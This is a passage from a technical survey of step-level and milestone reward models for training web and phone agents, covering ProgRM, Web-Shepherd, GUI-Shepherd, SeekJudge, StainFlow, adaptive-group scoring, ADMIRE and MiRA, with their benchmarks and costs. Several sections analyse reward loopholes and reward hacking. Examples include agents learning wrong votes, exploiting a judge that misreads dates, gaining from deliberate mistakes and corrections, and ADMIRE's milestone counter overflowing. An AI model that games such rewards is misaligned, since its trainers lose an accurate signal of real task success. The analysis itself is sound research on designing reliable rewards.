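Many of the remaining failures also had little to do with navigation. Of the 57 tasks that the best agent in the table failed, 35 were question-answering tasks, in which the agent has to read an article and write a suitable answer. Supervised training on app actions had made the model worse at these tasks, reducing the number it got right from 7 to 4. The researchers attribute this to a loss of general language ability. A progress reward can lead the agent to the right article, but it is less useful for teaching the agent to summarise it.

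Better estimates in the middle of an attempt also have a limited effect on training. If ProgRM's estimate for one state is too high, the agent gets too much reward for reaching that state and too little for leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.9, nine tenths of the error cancels. An error at the end of an attempt doesn't cancel, because no later step corrects it.

Mistakes about the last step did cause problems. After reinforcement learning with the ORM or the self-made labels, some agents gave an article a thumbs down when the instruction asked for a thumbs up, or made similar errors. Both reward models sometimes gave these attempts high scores. Compared with before reinforcement learning, the agent trained with the ORM completed three fewer in-page tasks, the agent trained with self-made labels completed one fewer, and the agent trained with environment labels completed two more.

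The environment can check which vote the agent cast, so it does not record the milestone after a wrong vote. With a recipe, pressing the wrong button counts only as an unmatched action at the end of a nearly complete attempt. In the example, the label stays at 0.75, and ProgRM has to learn the difference between 0.75 and 1 from a small detail in a long input.

The clearest change in behaviour was a fall in useless repetition, such as scrolling down again and again. Failures caused by this repetition fell most in agents trained with ProgRM, compared with supervised training or the ORM. This is consistent with how the rewards work. In an attempt that is going to fail, an ideal ORM gives no reward however often the agent scrolls. With a progress reward, useless scrolling brings no reward and delays the gains from any useful steps that follow. The synthetic successes may also have helped, because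 they contain filler that ProgRM learned to score as no progress.

### One step in the app, eight in the dungeon

With the environment labels and a history length of 3, the success rate fell from 62.00% (93 tasks) to 54.00% (81 tasks), which is three tasks fewer than before reinforcement learning. The drop is about 1.4 standard errors by the calculation above, so chance could account for it, but the arithmetic of the reward also suggests a problem.

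With k = 3, the agent normally receives each gain three times. But an attempt ends as soon as the agent succeeds, so the gain from the final step arrives only once. Compare attempt A with an attempt that takes the same first three steps and then scrolls until time runs out. If comparisons near the beginning reach back only to the start, the total rewards are:

| Attempt | k = 1, no discount | k = 1, discount 0.9 | k = 3, no discount | k = 3, discount 0.9 |
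|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in four steps | 1.00 | 0.86 | 2.25 | 1.85 |
| Reaches 0.75, then scrolls | 0.75 | 0.68 | 2.25 | 1.84 |

With k = 3, the agent has almost no reason to press the last button. A separate reward for success would correct this. ELE's agents received a large success reward in the sparse NetHack tasks, so it mattered little that the last bit of progress was counted fewer than eight times.

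Eight steps are also a tiny part of a NetHack game, where one keypress often moves the hero only one square. In the WikiHow app, one tap can complete a milestone, and three steps may be more than half of those a person needs to finish the task. *PROGRM* suggests that a larger k might help when episodes are very long or each action does very little.

Later work on visual agents also rewards one step at a time. *ViStep-RL* (2026) rewards the change in progress since the previous action and subtracts a penalty if the action was an error, such as an incorrect answer. Under ProgRM's labels, the thumbs down in attempt C gets zero reward, without a penalty.

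Training for longer helped more than any choice of labels. With environment labels and k = 1, increasing training from about 20,000 to 30,000 steps raised the success rate from 62.00% to 67.33% (101 tasks). The researchers report no run of that length for the ORM or the self-made labels, so the extra training might have helped those agents just as much.

### One version and no replication

*PROGRM* has one public version, dated 23 May 2025. The researchers promise to release the code once the paper is accepted. Nobody appears to have published a replication. The original experiment covers only one app, and the researchers say that ProgRM may not work as well elsewhere.

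Two later papers criticise the approach without testing it. Hao, Hao and colleagues (2026) object in *StainFlow* that methods like ProgRM may tie a task with several solutions to one definition of progress. Shang and colleagues argue that milestone rewards give too little credit to valid routes that differ from the reference.

ProgRM partly avoids this by keeping a separate recipe for each group of successes. An attempt that takes a new route also gets credit again once it rejoins a recipe. If an agent reaches the lobster article through a list of seafood recipes instead of a search, its browsing gets no credit, but opening the article still gets the label 0.50 if the algorithm recognises the click. The objection is strongest for a failed attempt that follows a route no earlier success has taken. Such an attempt may match no recipe, in which case all its labels are 0 even if it nearly succeeded.

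*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) also derives its milestones from successful attempts.

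## Human-labelled and model-judged steps in web and GUI tasks, 2025 to 2026

ProgRM's labels depend on earlier successes, so they give little guidance on a task no agent has completed or a route no successful attempt has taken. A person can judge whether one step of any attempt helped, and a language model can do the same less reliably but at a much larger scale. Several research groups have built reward models on such judgments, and three benchmarks measure how often the judgments are right.

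### Checklists for web tasks

Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Shepherd*, trained a model that writes a checklist for a web task and then scores each action against it. For the flight to Oslo, the checklist might be to enter the route and date, search, choose the cheapest flight, and pay. The model reads the page, the history and the action that the agent proposes. It writes a paragraph of feedback and then answers "Yes", "In Progress" or "No" for each item. With L items on the list, the reward is

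reward = (1/L) Σ [P(Yes) + 0.5 × P(In Progress)]

where P is the probability that the model gives to each answer. Suppose it gives the first item a 95% chance of "Yes" and 5% of "In Progress", the second item 10% and 60%, and answers "No" to the rest. The items score 0.975, 0.4, 0 and 0, so the reward is 0.34.

Progress here is the share of the task completed, and a model divides the task into parts. The model scores an action before the browser carries it out, so an agent can compare several actions without undoing any of them.

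The human annotators produced demonstrations. After three hours of training, each annotator wrote 20 tasks for each of three or four websites, from a total of 50. The annotators then carried out the tasks themselves and wrote programs to check for success. Reviewers discarded 15% of the results, which left 851 tasks and 9,473 correct actions.

Language models proposed alternatives to the human actions, and simple rules removed those that might also be valid, such as clicking on a search box before typing in it. The remaining 30,960 became the rejected actions, though no person marked them as wrong. Pairing each with the correct action gives about 31,000 step-level preference pairs. Kim and colleagues report 40,000, which is the number of correct and rejected actions added together. GPT-4o wrote the checklists, using the human demonstrations as a guide.

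### Choosing one action out of five

To test judges of this kind, the same researchers built WebRewardBench, which has 776 steps from 220 tasks. At each step, the judge must score the human's action above four rejected ones, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. A stricter measure counts a task only if the judge is right at every step. The table shows results when the judge receives a reference checklist.

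| Judge | Steps right, WebArena | Tasks right, WebArena | Steps right, unfamiliar kinds of site | Tasks right, unfamiliar kinds of site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.6% | 15.0% | 51.3% | 11.6% |
| Web-Shepherd, 3 billion parameters | 85.5% | 60.0% | 79.1% | 47.1% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 95.7% | 85.0% | 85.9% | 61.2% |

The WebArena part has only 20 tasks, of which the larger Web-Shepherd got 17 right and GPT-4o got 3. On unfamiliar kinds of site, the larger Web-Shepherd's score for whole tasks fell from 61.2% to 43.8% when it had to write its own checklists. Some of its lead may come from training on similar wrong answers, because GPT-4o-mini and a Qwen model supplied rejected actions for both the training data and the test.

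A search experiment is better evidence that the scores are useful. On 165 WebArena tasks, an agent proposed five actions at each step and took the one the judge scored highest.

| Agent | No judge | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Web-Shepherd (8 billion) as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39 tasks | 40 tasks | 57 tasks |
| GPT-4o | 52 tasks | 44 tasks | 65 tasks |

GPT-4o-mini's gain of 18 tasks is about 2.2 standard errors. The weaker judge made the stronger agent perform worse. Both agents are from 2024, so their success rates are weak evidence about current systems.

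Kim and colleagues also found three common errors by the judge in these searches. It gave low scores to actions that would help only later, such as scrolling down to find a "save" button. It sometimes overlooked what the agent had already done, which led the agent to repeat itself. The agent could never complete some checklists because they included things the site did not have, such as a customer reviews section.

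They left reinforcement learning to future work. The formula would have to change first, because it rewards the level of progress, so an agent could keep earning reward by waiting. This doesn't matter in a search, where all five actions start from the same state.

### People score 52,000 steps

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) had people judge the steps directly in *GUI-Shepherd*. In-house annotators saw an instruction, a phone screen and an action, and marked whether the action helped or hurt. The researchers dropped steps marked "unsure". Half of the 52,000 steps came from agents attempting tasks in AndroidWorld, a test environment with 116 phone tasks. The other half came from AndroidControl, a collection of recorded screens from a wider range of apps. GPT-4o then wrote a rationale for each label, and the researchers trained the GUI-Shepherd model to produce a rationale followed by a verdict.

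The paper gives no figures for pay, hours or agreement between annotators. If each label took 30 seconds, 52,000 labels would take about 430 hours, or 11 weeks of full-time work for one person. The true figure may well be higher. The dataset has equal numbers of good and bad steps, so the annotators may have labelled others that the researchers left out.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much the human labels helped. They trained one judge on human labels and two on labels from GPT-4o, then used each judge to choose among three proposed actions at every step. Experts checked 100 labels from each source. The last column gives task counts calculated from the published percentages.

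| Source of labels | Label accuracy | Accuracy of the trained judge | AndroidWorld tasks completed (of 116) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | | | 38 |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 86% | 86.3% | 39 |
| GPT-4o, improved prompt | 92% | 89.7% | 40 |
| People | 98% | 94.9% | 42 |

Human annotators produced better labels than GPT-4o, which led to a more accurate judge. It is unclear whether the agent also improved, because each result in the last column has a standard error of about five tasks. A better prompt closed half the gap between GPT-4o and the annotators at almost no cost, and newer models may close more of it.

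On AndroidControl, the agent alone chose the right type of action 77.4% of the time. This rose to 80.8% when the agent ranked three of its own proposals by their probabilities, and to 81.1% when GUI-Shepherd ranked them. Nearly all the gain on this test came from considering several actions, and the human labels added 0.3 points.

In reinforcement learning with PPO, the agent received GUI-Shepherd's verdict as a reward at every step. After this training it completed 47 AndroidWorld tasks, compared with 43 after training with only an outcome reward and 38 before training. The four-task difference between the two rewards could again be due to chance.

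The reward formula has a term for the verdict on each step and another for correctly formatted actions, but none for finishing the task. If a good step earns 1 and a bad one earns 0, ten good steps earn more than the five that would have completed the task. An agent could also gain by making a mistake and correcting it, because the correction counts as a good step. Chen and colleagues stopped each attempt after 15 steps, which limits this extra reward.

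### Judging steps in hindsight

GUI-Shepherd has to judge an action without seeing what follows, although often only later screens show whether the action was useful. A judge that waits until the attempt is over can use those screens, but *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that verdicts became less accurate as more screenshots from the same attempt were added, even though the decisive one was always included. Adding the same amount of meaningless image data did not reduce accuracy.

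Recent judges differ mainly in how they select evidence. According to Shang and colleagues, GUI-PRA, a 2025 system, selects relevant parts of the history and checks how the interface has changed.

SeekJudge first turns the attempt into text. For each step, one model call describes how the screen changed and another names the button or field the agent clicked. The Seek agent then reads this timeline. If it needs a detail, such as the date shown on a form, it chooses one screenshot and sends a question about it to a separate model call, which sees only that question and image. This exchange can last up to eight rounds. The same nine-billion-parameter model fills all four roles.

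People labelled about 20 attempts for this system. Wan and colleagues used those to refine the instructions for larger models, which then judged attempts at about 10,900 tasks. They trained the small model on these judgments to assign each step to one of nine classes, each with a fixed score, and to score the whole attempt.

StainFlow, by Hao and colleagues, follows the things that the task mentions, which they call entities. For the flight booking, these might be Oslo, 12 May and the confirmation page. Each entity has a "stain" s between 0 and 1, which a vision-language model updates after every step:

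sₜ = cₜ if the entity is on the screen, and γsₜ₋₁ if it is not

Here c is the model's confidence that it has recognised the entity, and γ sets how fast the stain fades. The value of γ is 0.8 for lasting things such as the open app and 0.5 for everything else. If the model recognises "12 May" with a confidence of 0.96 and the next two screens don't show the date, the stain falls to 0.48 and then 0.24.

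A step becomes a candidate key step if any stain is at least 0.9 or has changed at all. Fading is also a change, so most steps will probably qualify. The model then looks at the screens on which the relevant entities were prominent or changing, however far away they are, and accepts the candidate only if it established something new. The step's reward is

reward = 0.4 × (weighted average stain) + 0.6 × (1 for a key step, otherwise 0)

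Unlike milestone methods such as ADMIRE, StainFlow needs no list of stages in advance. But the first term of its reward, based on the stains, rewards an agent for keeping relevant things on the screen even if it doesn't use them. When Hao and colleagues used only this term, the average reward for steps in failed attempts was 0.62, not far below the 0.85 for steps in successful ones. With both terms, the averages were 0.41 and 0.78.

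### Scoring the action and its group

The adaptive-group method of Shang and colleagues, from October 2026, divides a finished attempt into groups of consecutive steps that serve the same subgoal. It infers the groups from what the agent wrote about its intentions. For the booking agent, one group might be filling in the form and another comparing flights. Because the groups come from the attempt itself, the method doesn't need a reference path, even when the agent takes a route that no earlier agent has taken.

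A language model, Qwen3.6-27B in the main experiments, then gives each action two labels. The first says whether the action was carried out, and the second says how it contributed to the subgoal. For a completed action, the contribution labels are worth:

- 1.0 for a milestone;
- 0.8 for a useful and efficient action;
- 0.6 for a useful but inefficient one;
- 0.4 for exploration;
- 0.2 for a redundant action;
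- 0 for a harmful one.

An action that failed scores 0 whatever its purpose. The model uses the same labels and values to score each group for its contribution to the whole task, and revises these scores once it has judged all the groups. The two levels combine as

reward = action score × (0.1 + 0.9 × group score)

Suppose the agent efficiently enters the right dates in a hotel form. Each action scores 0.8, but the group of actions is redundant and scores 0.2, which gives a multiplier of 0.28. The reward for each action is therefore 0.8 × 0.28, or 0.22. The same typing in a flight form whose group scores 0.8 would receive a reward of 0.66.

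The method takes each step's reward, subtracts the average over all steps in all attempts at the task, divides by the standard deviation, and adds half the result to GRPO's outcome advantage. With two successes in eight attempts, the outcome advantage is +1.73 for successes and −0.58 for failures. A step in a failed attempt whose reward is 1.5 standard deviations above average then gets −0.58 + 0.75 = +0.17, so training makes it more likely. A step equally far below average in a successful attempt gets 1.73 − 0.75 = +0.98, so training still reinforces it. When successes are rare, the process reward can reinforce good steps in failures more easily than it can discourage bad steps in successes. If all eight attempts fail, the process reward still separates better steps from worse ones.

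Each action is credited only with its own score, so an agent gains nothing by making a mistake in order to correct it, even though the correction earns a good score.

### Precision, recall and specificity

Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, of which 4 are wrong. A judge flags 5 steps as wrong, and 2 of those really are. If "wrong" is the positive answer:

- precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, 2/5 or 40%;
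- recall is the share of wrong steps that the judge flagged, 2/4 or 50%;
- specificity is the share of correct steps that it left alone, 13/16 or 81%.

The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 44%. The judge's accuracy is 15/20, or 75%. A judge that never flagged anything would be 80% accurate, so accuracy is a poor measure when errors are rare.

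The figures also depend on which answer counts as positive. If "good" is positive, the same judge has a precision of 13/15, or 87%, a recall of 81% and a specificity of 50%. Of the two main benchmarks, CUARewardBench uses "positive" for a good step and CUAStepBench uses it for a wrong one.

### How accurate the judges are

*CUARewardBench* (2025) contains 272 attempts at desktop tasks by seven agents. Human annotators labelled 346 key steps, 182 good and 164 bad. They counted a step as good if it raised the chance of success, the definition that Setlur and colleagues used for mathematics. However, they relied on their own judgement instead of finishing the task many times to estimate that chance. They preferred good steps that were not obvious and bad steps that looked reasonable, and left out most redundant ones. The results therefore apply more to difficult decisions than to ordinary clicks.

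Shang and colleagues compared their method with other judges on these steps. The lenient prompt includes the attempt only up to the step being judged, while the strict prompt includes the whole attempt and instructs the judge to identify redundant steps and the first error.

| Judge | Accuracy | Good steps recognised (recall) | Bad steps caught (specificity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, lenient prompt | 67.3% | 95.1% | 36.6% |
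| Qwen3.6-27B, strict prompt | 70.8% | 69.8% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5, lenient prompt | 77.7% | 92.3% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5, strict prompt | 74.9% | 64.8% | 86.0% |
| StainFlow, Qwen3.6-27B | 62.1% | 64.3% | 59.8% |
| Adaptive groups, Qwen3.6-27B | 81.2% | 88.5% | 73.2% |

Grouping and two-level scoring raised the same underlying model's accuracy by more than ten points. Extra computation may explain part of the gain, but when the researchers ran the strict prompt three times and combined the answers by vote, accuracy reached only 73.4%, even though this used slightly more tokens than their method. The lead over GPT-5 is smaller, at 281 correct judgments to 269. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and the comparison includes none of the leading models of late 2026.

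*CUARewardBench* proposes accepting a judge's verdict on a step only when three combinations of model and prompt agree. This raised precision to 81.7%, and verdicts of "bad" were right 85.1% of the time. The three agreed on only about 45% of the steps (calculated from the published figures), so more than half would have no reward. The paper does not test the method in training.

Wan and colleagues built CUAStepBench to test SeekJudge. Because people labelled every step, it is closer to what a judge evaluates in training. It has 5,634 steps from 278 attempts across 177 applications, and about 500 of the steps are wrong. The counts below are calculated from published precision and recall, assuming exactly 500 wrong steps, and rounded to the nearest 5.

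| Judge | F1 | Wrong steps found | Wrong steps missed | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StainFlow, Qwen3.6-27B | 20.0 | 445 | 55 | 3,520 |
| SeekJudge, 9 billion parameters | 38.1 | 165 | 335 | 205 |
| Adaptive groups, Qwen3.6-27B | 40.1 | 285 | 215 | 635 |
| SeekJudge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash | 45.7 | 215 | 285 | 225 |

The adaptive-group method had the best F1, 40.1, in the comparison by Shang and colleagues. That comparison did not include the version of SeekJudge with larger models, which scored 45.7 in SeekJudge's own paper. That version still missed more than half of the errors, and about half of the steps it flagged were not errors. StainFlow flagged about 70% of all steps, but it was designed to reward key steps, so a low score may only mean that a step was ordinary.

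These attempts are harder than average because Wan and colleagues kept cases in which SeekJudge, running on larger models, was unsure whether the attempt had succeeded. A human expert who judged whole attempts also disagreed with the benchmark's labels fairly often, scoring an F1 of 82.2. The paper reports no human F1 for single steps, so it is unclear how close to 100 a perfect judge could get on them.

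### When a missed error becomes a reward

The agent is rewarded for any error the judge misses, so training makes that error more likely. Training also makes a useful action less likely if the judge marks it as wrong. The damage depends on whether the judge's mistakes are random.

If a judge gives 1 to every step it approves and 0 to every step it flags, and its mistakes are random, the adaptive-group method's rates on CUAStepBench imply an average reward of 0.88 for correct steps and 0.43 for wrong ones, a gap of 0.45. For the smaller SeekJudge, the averages would be 0.96 and 0.67, a gap of 0.29. In both cases the errors weaken the signal without reversing it, and more attempts can compensate for a weaker signal.

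Further attempts cannot correct for a mistake that the judge makes every time. Shang and colleagues describe a task in which the agent had to open a link in the latest email in a folder. The judge took an email dated 3/1/2024 to be later than one dated 12/1/2024, and gave the agent a score of 1.0 for opening the earlier one. If the judge consistently misreads dates like these, further attempts will reinforce the habit of opening the wrong email, which would be reward hacking.

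Many of the judges' mistakes look repeatable. Of the 65 steps on which the adaptive-group method disagreed with people in CUARewardBench, the researchers attributed 27 to poor knowledge of the application, such as looking for a setting in the wrong menu. Another 15 were misread screens, 12 were overlooked instructions, and 11 came from overrating a group's contribution. A judge that places a setting in the wrong menu will penalise the right one in every attempt. *CUARewardBench* gives a similar example for whole attempts. The task was to enlarge the text on a screen, but the agent magnified the entire screen. The judge accepted this because it lacked knowledge of the system's separate setting for text.

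The outcome reward offers some protection when the judge wrongly approves a step. If a script correctly marks the attempt as a failure, the resulting negative advantage counts against that step. ProgRM's agents were trained without this check, and some learned to vote thumbs down when the task asked for thumbs up.

### Results in training

Shang and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an agent with seven billion parameters, on tasks from OSWorld, a desktop environment in which scripts check the final result. All the trained agents received the outcome reward, and two also received process rewards. They tested each trained agent three times on all 140 tasks in the Chrome browser and two LibreOffice programs.

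| Training | All 140 tasks, mean and standard deviation | 75 training tasks | 65 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% ± 2.9 | 42.1% | 0.0% |
| Outcome reward only | 30.4% ± 5.1 | 51.4% | 6.2% |
| Outcome and SeekJudge | 31.4% ± 5.5 | 53.2% | 6.2% |
| Outcome and adaptive groups | 34.5% ± 5.7 | 56.4% | 9.2% |

The adaptive-group agent leads the outcome-only agent by 4.1 points, or about six tasks. With three tests each, the standard error of that difference is about 4.4 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. SeekJudge's lead is only one point.

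The standard deviations leave out variation between training runs, so the results don't show that adaptive groups would win again if the researchers repeated the training. The paper also reports single-run results, such as 40.6% for adaptive groups, but these are higher than the three-run mean for every agent and program, so the means are safer to use.

Adaptive groups had the highest mean in all three programs. On the 47 tasks for LibreOffice Impress, which makes presentations, the researchers also trained an agent with rewards from fixed windows of five screenshots, a less accurate way of judging steps. That agent averaged 38.1%, compared with 43.3% for adaptive groups and 41.6% for the outcome reward alone. The lower score fits the idea that inaccurate process rewards can be worse than none, but these differences are no larger than the noise.

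The untrained agent had failed all 32 attempts at each held-out task. On average, the adaptive-group agent completed about six of these tasks and the outcome-only agent completed four. There is therefore little evidence that process rewards help an agent with tasks well beyond its starting ability.

Hao and colleagues report larger gains on AndroidWorld. With outcome rewards, their agent's success rate rose from 48.3% to 54.3%, and adding StainFlow raised it to 60.3% or 62.3%, depending on the size of the model that judged the steps. The standard error of the difference between two such results is about 6.5 points, and the paper gives only one result for each setting. StainFlow identified wrong steps poorly in the benchmarks, so either its rewards help in ways that those tests don't measure, or some of the gain is due to chance.

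Wan and colleagues provide the strongest statistical evidence. They used SeekJudge to replace the scripts that normally provide the outcome reward, and trained two agents in each of three OSWorld domains. Averaged over the six settings, success on test tasks was 3.3 points higher with SeekJudge than with the scripts. Repeated runs suggested a standard error of 1.15 points.

However, this result has little to do with crediting individual steps, because GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same advantage. In SeekJudge's usual form, the reward for an attempt is its overall score plus twice the average score of its steps. The gain may come from judging whole attempts on a finer scale than pass or fail, or from accepting valid solutions that a script rejects. In a test on Impress, adding the step scores raised success from 33.6% to 38.8%, but using only a yes-or-no verdict from SeekJudge gave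 35.9%.

### What the judging costs

Without process rewards, the training system used by Shang and colleagues collected 92.3 attempts an hour. The rate fell by about a third, to 60.3, when the system waited for the judge to score each attempt before starting the next. When the judge ran in the background, the rate was 87.9.

Running the judge in the background hides the delay, but the judge still needs its own computing power. On CUARewardBench, the adaptive-group method used about 70,000 tokens per attempt, compared with 26,000 for the strict prompt and 190,000 for the lenient one, which reprocesses the earlier part of the attempt at every step. On CUAStepBench, SeekJudge used about 205,000 tokens and the adaptive-group method 124,000, both with the same underlying model.

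Wan and colleagues reduced the delay by describing each step while the agent was still working, which left only the final questions for the end. Time spent on anything other than running the agent and the environment fell from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round of interaction.

A small trained judge can be much cheaper than a large general one. Kim and colleagues put the cost of judging 1,000 cases at $4.67 with the smaller Web-Shepherd and $436 with GPT-4o, at 2025 prices. Human labels are a one-off expense for a judge like GUI-Shepherd, which can then score any number of attempts. At the assumed 30 seconds per label and $20 an hour, its 52,000 labels would have cost about $8,700. But a new application may need new labels, and an improving agent will start to make mistakes the original annotators never saw.

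## Milestones and learned potentials in web and GUI training, 2026

ProgRM extracts its recipes before reinforcement learning starts, so they can go out of date as the agent finds better ways to do a task. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (February 2026) describes ADMIRE, a method for phone agents that revises its milestones during training.

### Milestones that change with the agent

In each round of training, the agent makes eight attempts at each of four tasks. When an attempt succeeds, GPT-4o reads its actions and screenshots and writes a short list of the essential steps. It replaces names, dates and other details with placeholders so the list isn't tied to one version of the task. After a later success, GPT-4o compares the new attempt with the existing list. It is instructed to change the list only if the new attempt is clearly more direct, for example because the agent used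 a search bar instead of scrolling.

A task has no milestones until the agent succeeds at it once. After 100 epochs (passes through the training loop), 83.8% of the training tasks had milestones, and by the end of training 92.7% did. On tasks without milestones, the agent received only the outcome reward.

To check whether an action reaches a milestone, ADMIRE compares a short description of the action with the text of the milestone. A small language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each text into a vector, and the similarity s is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. If s is above 0.75, the milestone counts as reached and ADMIRE starts checking for the next one, so the agent can't collect milestones out of order.

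On 500 human-labelled pairs of texts, this method was right 81.3% of the time, compared with 85.4% for GPT-4o. The method took 11 seconds to process the pairs, while GPT-4o took 780.

The milestone reward depends on whether the attempt succeeded. Let K be the number of milestones on the list and k the number reached so far.

- In a successful attempt, a step that reaches a milestone gets s, and every other step gets 0.
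- In a failed attempt, every step gets k/K, and a step that reaches a milestone gets an extra 0.5 × s.

The total reward for a step is then

reward = outcome + 0.5 × format + 0.3 × 0.99^epoch × milestone reward

The outcome term is 1 for every step of a successful attempt and 0 for every step of a failed one. The format term is −1 for an invalid action and 0 otherwise. The weight on the milestone reward starts at about 0.3 and falls to 0.11 by epoch 100, so the outcome term gradually comes to dominate the reward. ADMIRE then subtracts the mean reward over all steps of all attempts at the task and divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does with whole attempts.

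### A failed attempt, step by step

In attempt C from the lobster-tail example, the agent finds the right article but gives it a thumbs down. Suppose the milestones are to search for the article, open it and press thumbs up, and that each matching action has a similarity of 0.8.

| Step | Action | Milestones reached | Milestone reward | After weighting by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Searches "lobster tails" | 1 of 3 | 0.33 + 0.40 = 0.73 | 0.22 |
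| C2 | Opens the right article | 2 of 3 | 0.67 + 0.40 = 1.07 | 0.32 |
| C3 | Opens the author's page | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| C4 | Goes back | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| C5 | Scrolls down | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| C6 | Presses thumbs down | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.20 |

Suppose the only other attempt, D, also fails. It makes the same search, which earns 0.22, and then scrolls through the results five times, earning 0.10 each time. With an outcome reward alone, both attempts would score zero and the agent would learn nothing from them. With ADMIRE, opening the right article gets an advantage of +2.18, each search gets +0.71, and each of D's scrolls gets −1.05.

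But the last four steps of attempt C get +0.42 each, including the detour to the author's page and the wrong vote. Steps in a failed attempt earn reward for the level of progress, as under the third corridor rule, so any action taken after the second milestone scores above average here. This matters most when every attempt fails. If some attempts succeed, their steps earn at least 1 each, normally far more than any step in a failed attempt, so the wrong vote gets a negative advantage.

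The text matching can also make mistakes that would be easy to spot on the screen. "Press thumbs down" is worded much like "press thumbs up". If its similarity were also 0.8, C6 would count as the third milestone and earn 0.42, the most of any step in the attempt. Opening the wrong article could match a milestone that says only to open an article, because a placeholder has replaced the title.

The published algorithm contains another loophole. After the agent reaches the last milestone, the algorithm keeps comparing new actions with it and adds 1 to k at every match, so k/K can rise above 1. With three milestones, six repeats of the last action would be enough to give a step in a failed attempt more reward than an ordinary step in a successful one. The code used for training may not have this flaw.

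### ADMIRE on AndroidWorld

The main experiments used the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. In the table, GPT-4o gave the step-judge agent a yes-or-no reward at every step, and the fixed-milestone agent used milestone lists that people had written. The task counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Training reward | 3B model (of 116) | 7B model (of 116) | 7B model, hard tasks (of 21) |
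|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 38 (32.8%) | 3 (14.3%) |
| Outcome only | 31 | 46 (39.7%) | 2 (9.5%) |
| Outcome and step judge | 32 | 42 (36.2%) | 3 (14.3%) |
| Outcome and fixed milestones | 33 | 48 (41.4%) | |
| ADMIRE | 36 | 51 (44.0%) | 4 (19.0%) |

ADMIRE beats the outcome reward by five tasks for each model. The standard error of such a difference is about six points, or seven tasks, if the results are independent. The paper marks ADMIRE's results as statistically significant but doesn't name the test or give the number of training runs.

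*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* presents its results on hard tasks as evidence that ADMIRE helps most when tasks are long. It doesn't state how many hard tasks there are, but the percentages fit a group of 21, in which each task is worth 4.8 points. ADMIRE's agent therefore completed four hard tasks, one more than the untrained model and two more than the agent trained on outcomes, and these numbers are too small to support the claim. The results by difficulty may also come from a different test than the overall results, because for the outcome reward they add up to 42 tasks instead of 46.

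On MobileMiniWob++, a set of 92 simpler tasks that the agents had not trained on, the 7B model scored 57.6% before training, 51.1% after training on outcomes and 61.1% after training with ADMIRE. A 1.5B model also did better with ADMIRE than with the other rewards on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, under all three reinforcement learning algorithms tested.

Keeping the milestones up to date seems to matter less than having them. The human-written lists, which never changed, came within three tasks of ADMIRE on AndroidWorld for both models. On MobileMiniWob++, they did slightly better than ADMIRE for the 7B model, at 63.0%. People and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, worked from the same instructions and here produced lists of about the same quality. Experts rated 87.7% of the final machine-written lists 4 or 5 out of 5.

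Removing the k/K term, which gives partial credit for failed attempts, hurt performance more than any other change. Adding the term to successful attempts also hurt performance.

Removing the decay did no harm, and the 7B model's score on MobileMiniWob++ rose slightly. The paper's explanation is that revised milestones stay useful throughout training. Dividing by the standard deviation may also explain the result. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, the outcome reward is the same for every step, and only the milestone reward varies. The division then cancels the milestone reward's weight, however small it has become.

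ADMIRE adds little training time. An epoch took 188 seconds on average, compared with 167 for the outcome reward and 388 for the GPT-4o step judge.

ADMIRE's scores are low for 2026, however. In the same month, another system was reported to complete every AndroidWorld task. The strongest big-company models in ADMIRE's comparison were GPT-4o, from 2024, at 34.5% and Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, at 41.0%. The experiment therefore compares ways of training small models, and a reward that raises an agent from 38 completed tasks to 51 may do little for one that already completes nearly all of them.

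### Subgoals before the first success

Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed MiRA, a method for web agents that sets its milestones before the agent tries the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the instruction, a screenshot of the first page and two worked examples for each kind of site, and divides the task into four subgoals. To find the total on an invoice, for example, the agent should go to the invoices section, search for the invoice, open it and read the total.

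An earlier version of the paper from March, *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026), explains why the researchers expected subgoals to help. They used a language model to sort failed attempts by cause. Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck repeating itself in 48% of all its attempts, far more often than it failed in any other way. An outcome reward indicates only that such an attempt failed, not where the agent stopped making progress.

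Subgoals are useful only if completing them correlates with success. Wang and colleagues tested this on attempts by a trained agent. The share of subgoals completed separated successful attempts from failed ones with an AUROC of about 0.84, meaning that a randomly chosen successful attempt had completed a larger share than a randomly chosen failed one about 84% of the time, counting ties as half. Of the attempts that completed every subgoal, 79% succeeded. But only 60% of the successful attempts had completed every subgoal, so in the other 40% the agent either succeeded another way or completed a subgoal that the checker missed.

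The agent in this test had been trained with MiRA, so it had already been rewarded for following subgoals of this kind. With the same subgoals and checker, 52% of the successful attempts by a Llama agent with eight billion parameters completed every subgoal, compared with 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With six subgoals instead of three, completing the full list was a better sign of success (85% against 73%), but a smaller share of successful attempts completed it (56% against 61%).

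### Two ways to label the same attempt

A second model, called the potential critic, learns to estimate progress from these subgoals. Gemini 2.5 Pro first checks which subgoals a successful attempt has completed after each step. If the agent completes subgoal j at step tⱼ and the next one at step tⱼ₊₁, the label rises in a straight line between them:

label at step t = (j + (t − tⱼ) / (tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ)) / K

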